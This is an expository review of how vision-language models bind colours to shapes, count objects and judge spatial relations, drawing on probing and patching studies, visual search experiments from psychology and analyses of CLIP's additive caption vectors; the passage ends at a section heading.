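# Binding, counting and spatial relations inside vision-language models

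## The binding problem and how vision-language models are built

Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue circle. The list "red, blue, square, circle" describes it correctly, but also describes an image of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two images apart, an observer has to represent which colour goes with which shape. Representing which features belong to the same object is called binding, and the difficulty of doing so is the binding problem. It arises in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, whenever an image contains more than one object.

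The difficulty follows from an efficient way of representing things. Suppose a network has one vector for each feature and represents a scene as the sum of the vectors for the features present. Addition ignores order, so

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

and the two scenes get the same representation. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, and trace a simple form of it back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It gets worse quickly as objects are added. If *n* objects all differ in colour and in shape, the feature list leaves *n*! possible pairings: 2 for two objects, 6 for three, 120 for five.

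A network could avoid the ambiguity by using a separate vector for every combination, such as one for "red square" and another for "blue square", but it would need many more vectors. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 feature vectors or 100 combination vectors, and adding ten sizes raises those numbers to 30 and 1,000. Researchers call the shared-feature scheme compositional and the one-vector-per-combination scheme conjunctive. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) argues that VLMs must use compositional codes, because objects in a purely conjunctive code would not interfere with one another. This inference from the models' errors does not establish where inside the model the interference happens.

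People seem to bind features by attending to objects one at a time, according to feature integration theory, Anne Treisman's account of visual attention. VLMs have no such step built in and process all parts of the image in parallel, as *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out. Their vectors may still bind features to some degree, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It defines binding as the information a representation contains about which of all possible objects are present. In the opening example, the feature list leaves two equally good candidates, so it lacks one bit of this information.

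Counting and spatial relations also depend on keeping objects distinct. Two red squares and three red squares give the same list of features, "red, square". To count them, a model has to represent each square separately and include each one exactly once. "The square is left of the circle" and "the circle is left of the square" contain the same objects and the same relation, but the objects swap roles.

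### From image to answer

When Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives a picture of 768 by 768 pixels and the question "What colour is the square?", it cuts the picture into 2,304 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns the colour values of each patch into a vector. The vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, updates these vectors layer by layer and mixes information between them. A small network called the projector then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the length that the language model accepts. In Qwen3-VL the projector also merges neighbouring vectors. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a study of how VLMs judge three-dimensional scenes, reports that this produces one image token for each cell of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 576 tokens for this picture.

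The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question tokens in a single sequence. Nothing in that sequence marks where one object ends and the next begins. A square that covers 40 cells arrives as 40 vectors, and the model has to group them as one object. After the last layer, a linear map uses the vector at the final prompt token to score every word in the vocabulary, and "red" should score highest.

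Tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer the model multiplies every token's vector *x* by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which token *i* reads from token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens that *i* can attend to. Token *i* then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In the example, the final token might form a query that matches the keys of the image tokens on the square, and those tokens' values would encode "red". A query that also partly matches the circle's tokens would retrieve a mixture of red and blue. The formula does not depend on the tokens' positions, so models have to supply position separately, most often through rotary codes,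 which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

In the vision encoder, any patch can attend to any other, but in Qwen3-VL's language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so their vectors cannot depend on it. Any information they contain about the square and the circle is the same whether or not the question asks about colour.

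Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. The layer first adds the output of attention, then the output of a small network that processes one token at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. Information added at layer 5 can therefore still be there at layer 20, and a researcher can read or replace the vector at any layer in between.

CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI released in 2021, compresses a whole image into one vector and a caption into another, then compares the two vectors to score how well the image and caption match. It does not generate text, and its text encoder cannot access individual image patches to determine which one was red.

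### Reading and changing internal vectors

Most of what researchers know about binding in VLMs comes from linear probes, activation patching and steering. The red square and the blue circle can illustrate all three methods. The square is on the left, the circle is on the right, and the model has to name the colour of the object on the left.

A linear probe tests what information a vector contains. The researcher collects image-token vectors *h* from many pictures, with objects of many colours on both sides of the picture, and fits a linear function, ŷ = Wh + b, to predict the colour from the vector. If the function also predicts well on new pictures, the vectors contain colour information that a linear function can extract.

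Activation patching tests what a vector does. It needs a second run, for example with a green triangle on the left, a black star on the right, and a question about the object on the right. The correct answer is "red" in the first run and "black" in the second. The researcher copies the residual-stream vector at the final token of the second run into the first, at one chosen layer, and lets the first run continue. If the answer stays "red", the copied vector made no difference at that layer. If it becomes "black", the vector carried the colour itself. If it becomes "blue", which appears nowhere in the second run, the vector must have carried something like "the object on the right", which the remaining layers then applied to the first picture. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, use this design with three coloured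 squares in a row. They run it on 100 pairs of images per setting and record the average probability the model gives the outcome of interest.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector instead of copying one. Subtracting the average image-token vector for many red squares from the average for many blue squares gives a direction from red to blue. Adding it to the tokens on the red square should move the answer towards "blue" if the model uses that direction. A random vector of the same length serves as the control, since any large enough change can disturb an answer. Dan steered Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B by swapping the depths of two objects inside their image tokens at layer 12. At four times the natural size of the change, the swap had a small but real effect, flipping 6.7 to 8.8% of answers, compared with 2.1 to 2.9% for random vectors.

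A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe can detect an object's colour in a direction that no later layer uses, or at a token from which the final token takes nothing. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Dan gives an example with Qwen3-VL-4B, using statements about scenes in which the flat picture suggests the wrong answer. A probe at the final token recovered the truth of 65.8% of the statements, while the model's own answers were right on 51.0%. But a separate program that had only pixel measurements of the objects, and no access to the model, reached 65.2%. The probe may therefore have found only similar measurements in the model and worked out the answers from them, so its higher score doesn't establish that the model represents the correct answers.

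Patching and steering come closer to showing what a model uses, but they also have problems. For example, an object's depth in Dan's scenes is strongly correlated with its row in the picture, so the depth swap cannot show whether the model relied on depth or row.

### Test sets and current accuracy

Three test sets recur in this research. What'sUp, which Amita Kamath and colleagues published in 2023, consists of photographs of one object left of, right of, on, under, in front of or behind another, such as a chair. COCO-spatial, from the same group, consists of everyday photographs from the COCO collection that show a spatial relation between objects; Cui and colleagues use 2,687 of them. CV-Bench consists of questions about counting, spatial relations, depth order and relative distance, based on annotated images from older collections, according to *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026).

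The leading models now do well on simple spatial questions. Dan ran three of them on the depth and distance parts of CV-Bench. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two overlapping shapes is in front, on an easy set and a hard one. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes questions about the relative position of objects in 20 scenes. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng et al., 2026) tested nine models on counting, using dots and photographs. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, it published scores on CountBench, a set of photographs with two to ten objects.

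| Test | Source | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to the camera (CV-Bench) | Dan | Claude Opus 5.5 98.2, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7, GPT-5.5 95.0 |
| Which of two objects is closer to a third (CV-Bench) | Dan | Claude Opus 5.5 95.3, Gemini 3.6 Flash 91.7, GPT-5.5 90.3 |
| Which shape is in front, easy set | Zhang | 100 for five of six closed models |
| Which shape is in front, hard set | Zhang | Gemini 4 Argon 96.7, GPT-6 Astra 91.3, Claude Opus 5.5 85.2 |
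| Relative position | *Ropedia Xperience 2* | GPT-6 Astra 92.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.6 |
| Photographs, 2–10 objects (CountBench) | Qwen | Gemini 3 Pro 97.3, Qwen3.5 97.2, GPT-5.2 91.9, Claude Opus 4.5 90.6 |
| Dots, up to 60 | Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96, Claude Sonnet 5 72 |
| Photographs, 2–10 objects (PixMo-Count) | Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.2, Gemini 3.7 Flash 88.9, Claude Sonnet 5 74.4 |
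| Photographs, 8–80 objects | Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51, Claude Sonnet 5 24 |

The CV-Bench scores probably overstate the models' ability to judge depth somewhat. In 85% of the benchmark's depth questions, the nearer object is also lower in the frame, so a model could score well using only the objects' positions in the picture. The three models make 60 to 82% of their depth errors on the 88 photographs where this pattern doesn't hold. On Dan's rendered scenes, where height in the frame is misleading as often as it is helpful, the same models score between 76 and 86%.

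Counting is more uneven. All nine models that Jia and colleagues tested are at or near perfect up to four dots, but they diverge beyond that. Gemini 3.7 Flash stays above 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots, Grok 4.20 only up to three. Scenes that require more than finding and adding up objects are harder still. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses images with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice, and asks a group of about seven questions for each target. People got every question in a group right 96% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

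Most of the mechanistic work is on smaller, open models, because probing and patching require access to internal vectors and the leading models are closed. Cui and colleagues, for example, study five open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. On some simple tests, smaller models do about as well as the leading ones. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 95.8% on CV-Bench's depth questions, level with Gemini 3.6 Flash. But on the dot arrays, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 52%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash makes no errors.

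The leading models also often reason at length before they answer. In the counting tests of Jia and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, while the Qwen models used none. In *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on a controlled test of spatial judgement from 61.3% to 95.3%. A mechanism found in a small model's immediate answers may therefore explain only part of how a leading model reaches its answers.

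## Visual search tests borrowed from psychology

In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory to explain how people bind features. In the first stage, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically, across the whole visual field at once. In the second, attention selects one location at a time and joins the features there into an object. After the first stage alone, a person knows that the scene contains something red and something square, but not whether they are the same thing.

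The theory predicts how long people need to find an object. A red square among blue squares is the only red item, so people should find it equally fast among 5 items or 50. A red square among blue squares and red circles shares its shape with the squares and its colour with the circles, so people have to attend to the items in turn. If each check takes *t* milliseconds, checking all *n* items when there is no target takes *nt*, while finding a target takes (*n* + 1)*t*/2 on average. Each added item should therefore add twice as much time when the target is absent. Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses as its human benchmark a 2010 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which each added item increased search time by 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent.

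The theory also predicts that people will join features wrongly when attention is limited. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982 by showing people coloured shapes for 200 milliseconds. Participants sometimes reported seeing one shape's colour combined with another's form. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

Later work weakened the distinction between the two kinds of search. In Wolfe's Guided Search model, attention goes first to items that resemble the target, so someone looking for a red square can skip everything blue. John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys argued in 1989 that search gets harder the more the distractors resemble the target and the less they resemble each other, which makes difficulty a matter of degree. Other researchers proposed that people process all items at once but with limited capacity, which can also make search times rise with the number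 of items.

Some recent human data favour these revisions. In *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people looked for a solid yellow square among 4 to 256 items. They slowed down as displays grew, even when all the distractors were yellow circles and the target could be found by shape alone. When the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, replacing some of them with blue circles made the search easier, probably because people ignored everything blue. The original feature integration theory predicts neither result. Under that theory, a target with a unique shape should be equally fast to find in any display, and if people check every item in turn, swapping one distractor for another should make no difference. A drop in a VLM's accuracy as displays get fuller is therefore not enough to diagnose a binding failure.

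### The first tests on vision-language models

Declan Campbell and colleagues were the first to apply these tests systematically to VLMs, in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on visual search, counting and scene description. A model's answer has no obvious reaction time, so they measured accuracy, as psychologists sometimes do when people have to answer quickly.

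In the search task, models had to say whether an image contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. In a comparison task, they had to find a green circle among red circles. The images had 4 to 50 distractors, and half of them contained the target. Each task had 1,000 images, plus another 1,000 with rendered three-dimensional objects. All four models found the green circle every time, however many red circles there were. When searching for the green L, which is defined by a conjunction of color and shape, they scored about 90% with five objects and much less as the number grew.

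*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used the same image generator and reported scores for each number of objects. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without a target, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero. On flat shapes, GPT-4o scored 0.71 with 20 objects, 0.25 with 40 and 0.46 with 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.55 with 20 objects to 0.10 with 50. But GPT-4o scored 0.81 with 50 three-dimensional objects, so performance depends a lot on what the objects look like.

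Campbell and colleagues tested counting with images of 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. This limit is close to the four to six objects that people can take in at a glance. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion Ultra, had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

The counting images also varied in how many features the objects shared. For each number of objects, there were images where the objects were all identical, differed only in colour, differed only in shape, or differed in both. Models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical.

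A scene description task tested overlap more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. Campbell and colleagues measured overlap in "feature triplets", which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X.

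The number of triplets can vary while the number of objects stays fixed. Suppose two images each contain 12 objects. In one, every object has its own colour and its own shape, so there are no triplets. The other uses only three colours and four shapes, so it has many. Both images are equally crowded and need equally long descriptions, so if crowding were the only problem, models would make as many errors on both. In the experiment, errors rose with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects, so crowding can explain only part of the errors.

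The error score is fairly crude, however. It counts the edits needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so both omitting an object and swapping two colours count as errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* separates such cases, classing an error as attribute binding only if the model identifies the objects correctly but gives an attribute to the wrong one.

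### Why shared features might cause interference

Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to the shared representations that help a network generalize. A network that represents "red" the same way for every object can apply what it learns from red triangles to other red objects. With a separate representation for each combination of color and shape, it would have to learn about red squares from scratch. But shared representations also let objects interfere with one another. On this view, fine-tuning could remove the interference by giving the model separate representations, but the model would then generalize less well.

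Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether three open models represent each colour and shape with a code shared across objects. They showed each model single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, at 81 positions, and averaged the vectors at the letter's location. If the codes are shared, a red L should be partly similar to a red T and to a blue L. If each combination has its own code, a red L should be similar only to another red L. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the similarities correlated at 0.93 with the shared-code pattern and 0.63 with the separate-code pattern. The figures were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3 12B. Both patterns predict that one red L will match another, which probably explains why even the separate-code pattern correlates fairly well.

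Shared codes alone don't explain why errors are more likely when objects share features, because shared features make a scene less ambiguous, measured by the number of possible colour-shape pairings. Three objects with three different colours and three different shapes have six possible pairings, but a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle have only two: the correct one, and a yellow X with two green triangles.

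Objects that share features cause trouble if the model uses one feature to look up another. If two objects are green, for example, attention to "green" can return a mixture of their shapes. Attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is consistent with this. Haputhanthri and colleagues gave the model scenes with one target and 49 distractors, a third of which shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Among the distractors, those that shared a feature with the target received most of the attention. Shared features also weaken the position IDs that VLMs use to retrieve an object's features, according to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025).

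The effect of overlap on counting may have a different cause. Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before giving the total. With different objects, a model can write "a red star, a blue heart" and check which ones it has already listed. With ten identical objects, it can't use its descriptions to tell them apart. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. In that study, people and models counted up to eight irregular shapes. When the shapes overlapped, giving each its own colour made the models more accurate but did not make people significantly faster or more accurate.

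### Image resolution and training data

Poor results on crowded images could simply mean that the model cannot make out small objects. Three of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues used help to rule this out. In each, models had to say whether a display of up to 256 items contained a yellow square, and there were two kinds of distractor:

| Distractors | What identifies the yellow square | Result for three Google models |
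|---|---|---|
| Blue squares and blue circles | Colour | Under 5% errors at every size |
| Yellow circles and blue circles | Shape | Highly accurate, with somewhat more errors in large 3D displays |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Colour and shape together | Over 50% errors at 256 items when there was no target |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B could evidently make out both the colours and the shapes, but they failed when they had to combine the two. In the last condition they reported a yellow square in displays that contained only yellow circles and blue squares. Illusory conjunctions would produce this error, but so would a tendency to answer "present" when unsure, and the models did show strong biases of this kind. With a third kind of distractor in 3D scenes, they switched to answering "absent" and missed up to 79% of targets.

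Tests on vision encoders also suggest that they retain binding information. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP. A small classifier had to identify the colour and shape of a 14-pixel target among 10 to 50 distractors. An answer counted only if the classifier was also right after the target swapped its colour or shape with another object. The classifier scored 93.5% when it could learn which image patches to attend to, but at most 3.5%, close to the chance level of 2.8%, when it received one vector for the whole image.

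Averaging explains much of this loss. If the target covers *M* of *N* patches, a change to the target moves the average vector by only about *M*/*N* as much as it moves the target's own vectors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* similarly reports that in several vision transformers, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. VLMs that pass patch vectors to the language model should therefore have the information available, at least for simple shapes.

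Lack of practice is harder to rule out. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. When all the digits had the same colour, its accuracy fell as distractors were added. Fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 examples with up to 49 distractors improved it substantially, even on images with 50 to 99 distractors. The improvement carried over to finding a T among Ls, but not to finding digits that the model had to identify by colour and shape together, which is the case that matters most for binding.

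Burden and colleagues also found that accuracy fell with set size in a task that required no feature binding. GPT-4o found a circle that was clearly larger than the others 83% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. When the difference in size was small, it averaged 43% and did worse with more distractors. As Duncan and Humphreys' theory predicts, similarity between target and distractors can be enough to make a search hard.

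### Making models process objects one at a time

If interference between objects causes the errors, models should do better when they process fewer objects at once. Campbell and colleagues tested this by showing three pairs of objects either in one image or in three separate images. GPT-4V named all the colours and shapes correctly in 85% of trials with one image and in 100% with three. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether two objects had the same colour or shape rose from 88% to 98%. Separate images may also give each object more image tokens, which could explain some of the gain.

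Izadi and colleagues kept the image whole but drew three horizontal lines across it and told the model to scan it strip by strip. GPT-4o's average search score on flat shapes rose from 0.48 to 0.73, and its accuracy in counting 10 to 20 shapes rose from 12% to 39%. The scanning instructions were not enough without the lines. The lines helped less on photographs, where GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 30% to 36% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell slightly.

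Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gains on flat shapes also look suspicious. With the lines, it counted correctly in 45% of images with 12 objects, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but in only 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. Three lines divide an image into four strips, so the model may have favoured multiples of four instead of counting the objects in each strip.

Budny and colleagues tested whether written reasoning and image tools help models count shapes. Models trained to reason counted separate shapes in different colours with 99.7% accuracy, but reasoning made no significant difference when the shapes overlapped. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the image, made no errors on separate shapes, even when they were all the same colour, but it also failed to improve on overlapping ones. Working through objects in turn seems to help only if the model can single out each object, for example with a unique description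 or a crop.

Molmo, a family of open VLMs, learned to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that as Molmo-7B wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention focused on the corresponding object, although its training had never specified where it should attend. The match was closest in layer 19.

To find out whether attention determined the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence. The model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they used an earlier object's pattern instead, the model pointed to that object again but then returned to where it had left off, so it must have kept some record of its progress. A few attention heads in layer 19, which the paper calls search heads, accounted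 for most of the effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has similar heads, and disabling even a few of them greatly reduced its accuracy.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one to give only the answer and a "pointing" version to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. For visual search, both trained on 2,000 scenes of 50 objects with at most one target. Both were nearly perfect on new scenes with one target, but only the pointing version remained accurate when scenes contained up to 50 copies of the target, which should make the task easier. For counting, both trained on scenes with up to 10 objects. On scenes with 11 to 15, the answer-only version's accuracy dropped to zero as the count rose, while the pointing version still did well.

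Further comparisons suggest that the coordinates themselves matter. A version that wrote dots instead of coordinates before the same descriptions did worse, and so did a version that wrote the coordinates after each description. The model seems to benefit from fixing a location before naming the features there, which is the order that feature integration theory proposes for people.

However, the generalization tests were somewhat easier for the pointing version. In the search task, it could stop at the first target, so extra copies of the target let it finish sooner. In the counting task, it numbered each object as it went and only had to repeat the last number, whereas the answer-only version had not been trained on any answer above 10. On photographs, the pointing version again generalized better to larger counts, but both versions performed poorly even on the numbers they had been trained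 on.

### Do current models show the human pattern?

Wick tested older and newer models on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts, in displays of 4 to 32 letters. To get something comparable to reaction time, Wick counted the reasoning tokens that the models used before answering. All the models were perfect when the red T stood among black Ts only, and their effort stayed flat. The results for the conjunction search were:

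| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters (%) | Extra tokens per added letter, target present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | no reasoning |
| o4-mini | 54 | no clear trend |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 90 | no reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 5.0 |

GPT-4o and o4-mini performed at chance level, while the newer models made few errors. Like people, GPT-5.5 still needed more effort as the display grew. Blurring the letters hardly affected accuracy, and GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp letters as on mildly blurred ones, so the extra effort was probably not due to difficulty reading them.

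Claude Opus 4.8 typically used about five tokens per answer, regardless of the number of letters. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must go through the objects in writing to avoid binding errors. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 90% right without reasoning. These models may have learned to bind well enough in a single pass for displays of this size. The tests stopped at 32 letters, so the models may still fail on larger displays.

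Models reproduce other parts of the human pattern less consistently. In the colour-and-shape search, GPT-5.5 used 5.0 extra tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent, the reverse of the human order. Wick takes this as a sign that models don't check every item before they answer "no". But when GPT-5.5 had to find a black T among black Ls, it used 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, which is the human order. The reversal may therefore be specific to one kind of display.

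The newer models can also fail at tasks people find easy, such as spotting a tilted bar among vertical ones. Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical bars. GPT-5.5 made no errors but used far more tokens than when looking for a vertical bar among tilted ones.

Dot tests by Jia and colleagues showed that the best models are no longer limited to counting about five objects. The models in Wick's tests also had little trouble picking out what to count. When asked to count the Ts in displays of up to 32 letters, one to four of which were Ts, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand reasoning tokens per image on the displays with the most letters.

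## Why CLIP confuses which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP is a simple case for studying binding errors, because it compares an image with a caption using just one vector for each. Call the image's vector *i* and the caption's vector *t*. CLIP scales both to length 1, and its score for the match is their dot product:

s(I, T) = i · t = Σₖ iₖtₖ

CLIP learns from batches of *N* images and their *N* captions. It scores every image against every caption, and the loss for image *j* is low when its own caption gets the highest score:

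Lⱼ = −log [ exp(s(Iⱼ, Tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(Iⱼ, Tₖ)/τ) ]

Here τ is a learned constant that sets how much small differences in score matter. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images, and training with these losses is called contrastive training. An image's caption only has to score higher than the other captions in the batch, most of which describe something quite different.

Now suppose that the text encoder gives each word a fixed vector and adds them up, which leads to the superposition catastrophe described earlier. The captions "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" then get the vectors

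t₁ = red + cube + blue + sphere
t₂ = blue + cube + red + sphere

These are the same vector, so i · t₁ = i · t₂ for every image. The scores tie even if the image vector records exactly which colour goes with which shape.

A term for each attribute-object pair would make the captions different. If t₁ also contains p(red, cube) + p(blue, sphere), and t₂ contains p(blue, cube) + p(red, sphere), the scores differ by

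i · [p(red, cube) + p(blue, sphere) − p(blue, cube) − p(red, sphere)]

This difference is zero unless the image vector has a component in the same direction. CLIP could therefore confuse the captions because one of its encoders leaves out the pairings, or because both encode them in directions that do not line up.

### Evidence that CLIP's vectors are nearly sums

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested how close CLIP's caption vectors come to being sums. They used captions such as "an image of a [attribute] [object]" and approximated each vector as

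u(a, o) ≈ u₀ + uₐ + uₒ

The vector u₀ is the average over all captions, and uₐ is the average over all captions with attribute *a*, minus u₀. The object vector uₒ is computed the same way. Trager and colleagues call uₐ and uₒ "ideal words" and prove that these averages give the best additive approximation.

On the labels of MIT-States, a photo collection with 115 adjectives and 245 objects, the approximation had an average squared error of 0.23, compared with an average squared distance of 0.78 between two caption vectors. On a collection of shoe photographs, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. The approximation is therefore fairly good but leaves out a sizeable part of each vector.

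The missing part contributed little to recognition. With a separate vector for each of the 28,175 possible MIT-States captions, CLIP chose the right adjective and object for 7.7% of the photographs. When the caption vectors were built from only 360 ideal words, it chose correctly for 11.5%. On the shoe photographs, using ideal words lowered accuracy slightly, from 12.4% to 10.8%.

Some of the additive structure comes from the captions, which repeat the same words in the same template. Even a text encoder with random weights produced roughly additive vectors for such captions. Training also contributes, since only the trained encoder showed the same structure for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words. CLIP also captures some meaning that is specific to a pair of words. When Trager and colleagues calculated the vector for "green" from "green house" alone and amplified it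 in an image generator, the pictures looked more like greenhouses.

*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) found similar evidence for images. It averaged CLIP's image vectors for three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations in CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple solids. A linear model could predict whether a combination was present from the scores for its colour and its shape, with a mean average precision of up to 0.971 out of 1.

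Most of Trager and colleagues' captions describe a single object, where there is nothing to confuse. But additivity has a consequence for scenes with two. Under mild conditions, they prove, caption vectors are exactly additive if and only if the model treats attribute and object as independent given the image. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, this independence is wrong, because the red thing is always the cube. Additive vectors also force the equation

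s(red cube) + s(blue sphere) = s(red sphere) + s(blue cube)

The two true descriptions therefore cannot both score higher than the two false ones. CLIP should make binding errors even when each caption names only one object, to the extent that its caption vectors are additive.

### Bag-of-words behaviour

A model that ignores how words are arranged treats a caption as a "bag of words". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) to test for this on photographs. The attribution part has 28,748 cases in which the model must choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a version with the two adjectives swapped, in which the cat is open and the door crouched. The relation part has 23,937 cases in which the two objects swap roles,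 as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing gives 50% on both parts.

CLIP got 62% on attribution. BLIP and X-VLM, two other models of the time, got 88% and 87%, so not all models that match images with text had this weakness. CLIP averaged 59% across the 48 relations and got 49% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of". BLIP was no better at left and right, with 51% and 49%.

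Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that CLIP behaves this way because its training rarely requires anything more. CLIP has to pick out a caption about a horse eating grass from captions about kitchens and football matches, and the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to do that. To test this shortcut, they shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and measured how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first for an image. Accuracy fell from 50% to 42% when they shuffled only nouns and adjectives, and to 34% when they shuffled all the words. CLIP evidently uses word order to some extent, but it can do much of the task without it.

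If the shortcut is the cause, training on captions that differ only in word order should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues created NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with such captions and with similar-looking images. The attribution score rose from 62% to 71%, and the relation score rose from 63% to 81%. The 63% is slightly higher than the figure in their breakdown by relation.

However, the breakdown by relation raises doubts about what NegCLIP learned. It scored 99% on "wearing" but only 50% on left and right, which make up almost two thirds of the relation cases. It improved from 54% to 75% on "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". A model that had learned to judge depth should have improved on both. NegCLIP may instead have learned which object people usually mention first.

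Some benchmarks of this kind can be solved without the image, because a language model can reject a wrong caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" as implausible. According to Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2023 that several benchmarks had this flaw. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model binds well. Hsieh and colleagues' own benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that are fluent and plausible. On two of its parts, which replace a relation or swap two objects, text-only models score at most 50%, while people score 97% and 99%. Garg and Shani measured 69% and 62% for CLIP, so its confusion persists when the text gives no clues.

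In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, first released in 2022, Martha Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP on rendered scenes instead of photographs. Each caption described one object. For a scene with a yellow sphere and a red cube, the captions might be "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "purple cylinder". CLIP again had trouble matching colours to shapes.

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) object that this test may be unfair. CLIP learned to match captions to whole images, and "yellow cube" mentions a feature of each object, while "yellow sphere" leaves the cube out. They therefore gave CLIP two captions that each described both objects, one correct and one with the colours swapped. CLIP still scored only 58% on CLEVR scenes and 50% on rendered animals.

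### Probes find the pairings in each encoder

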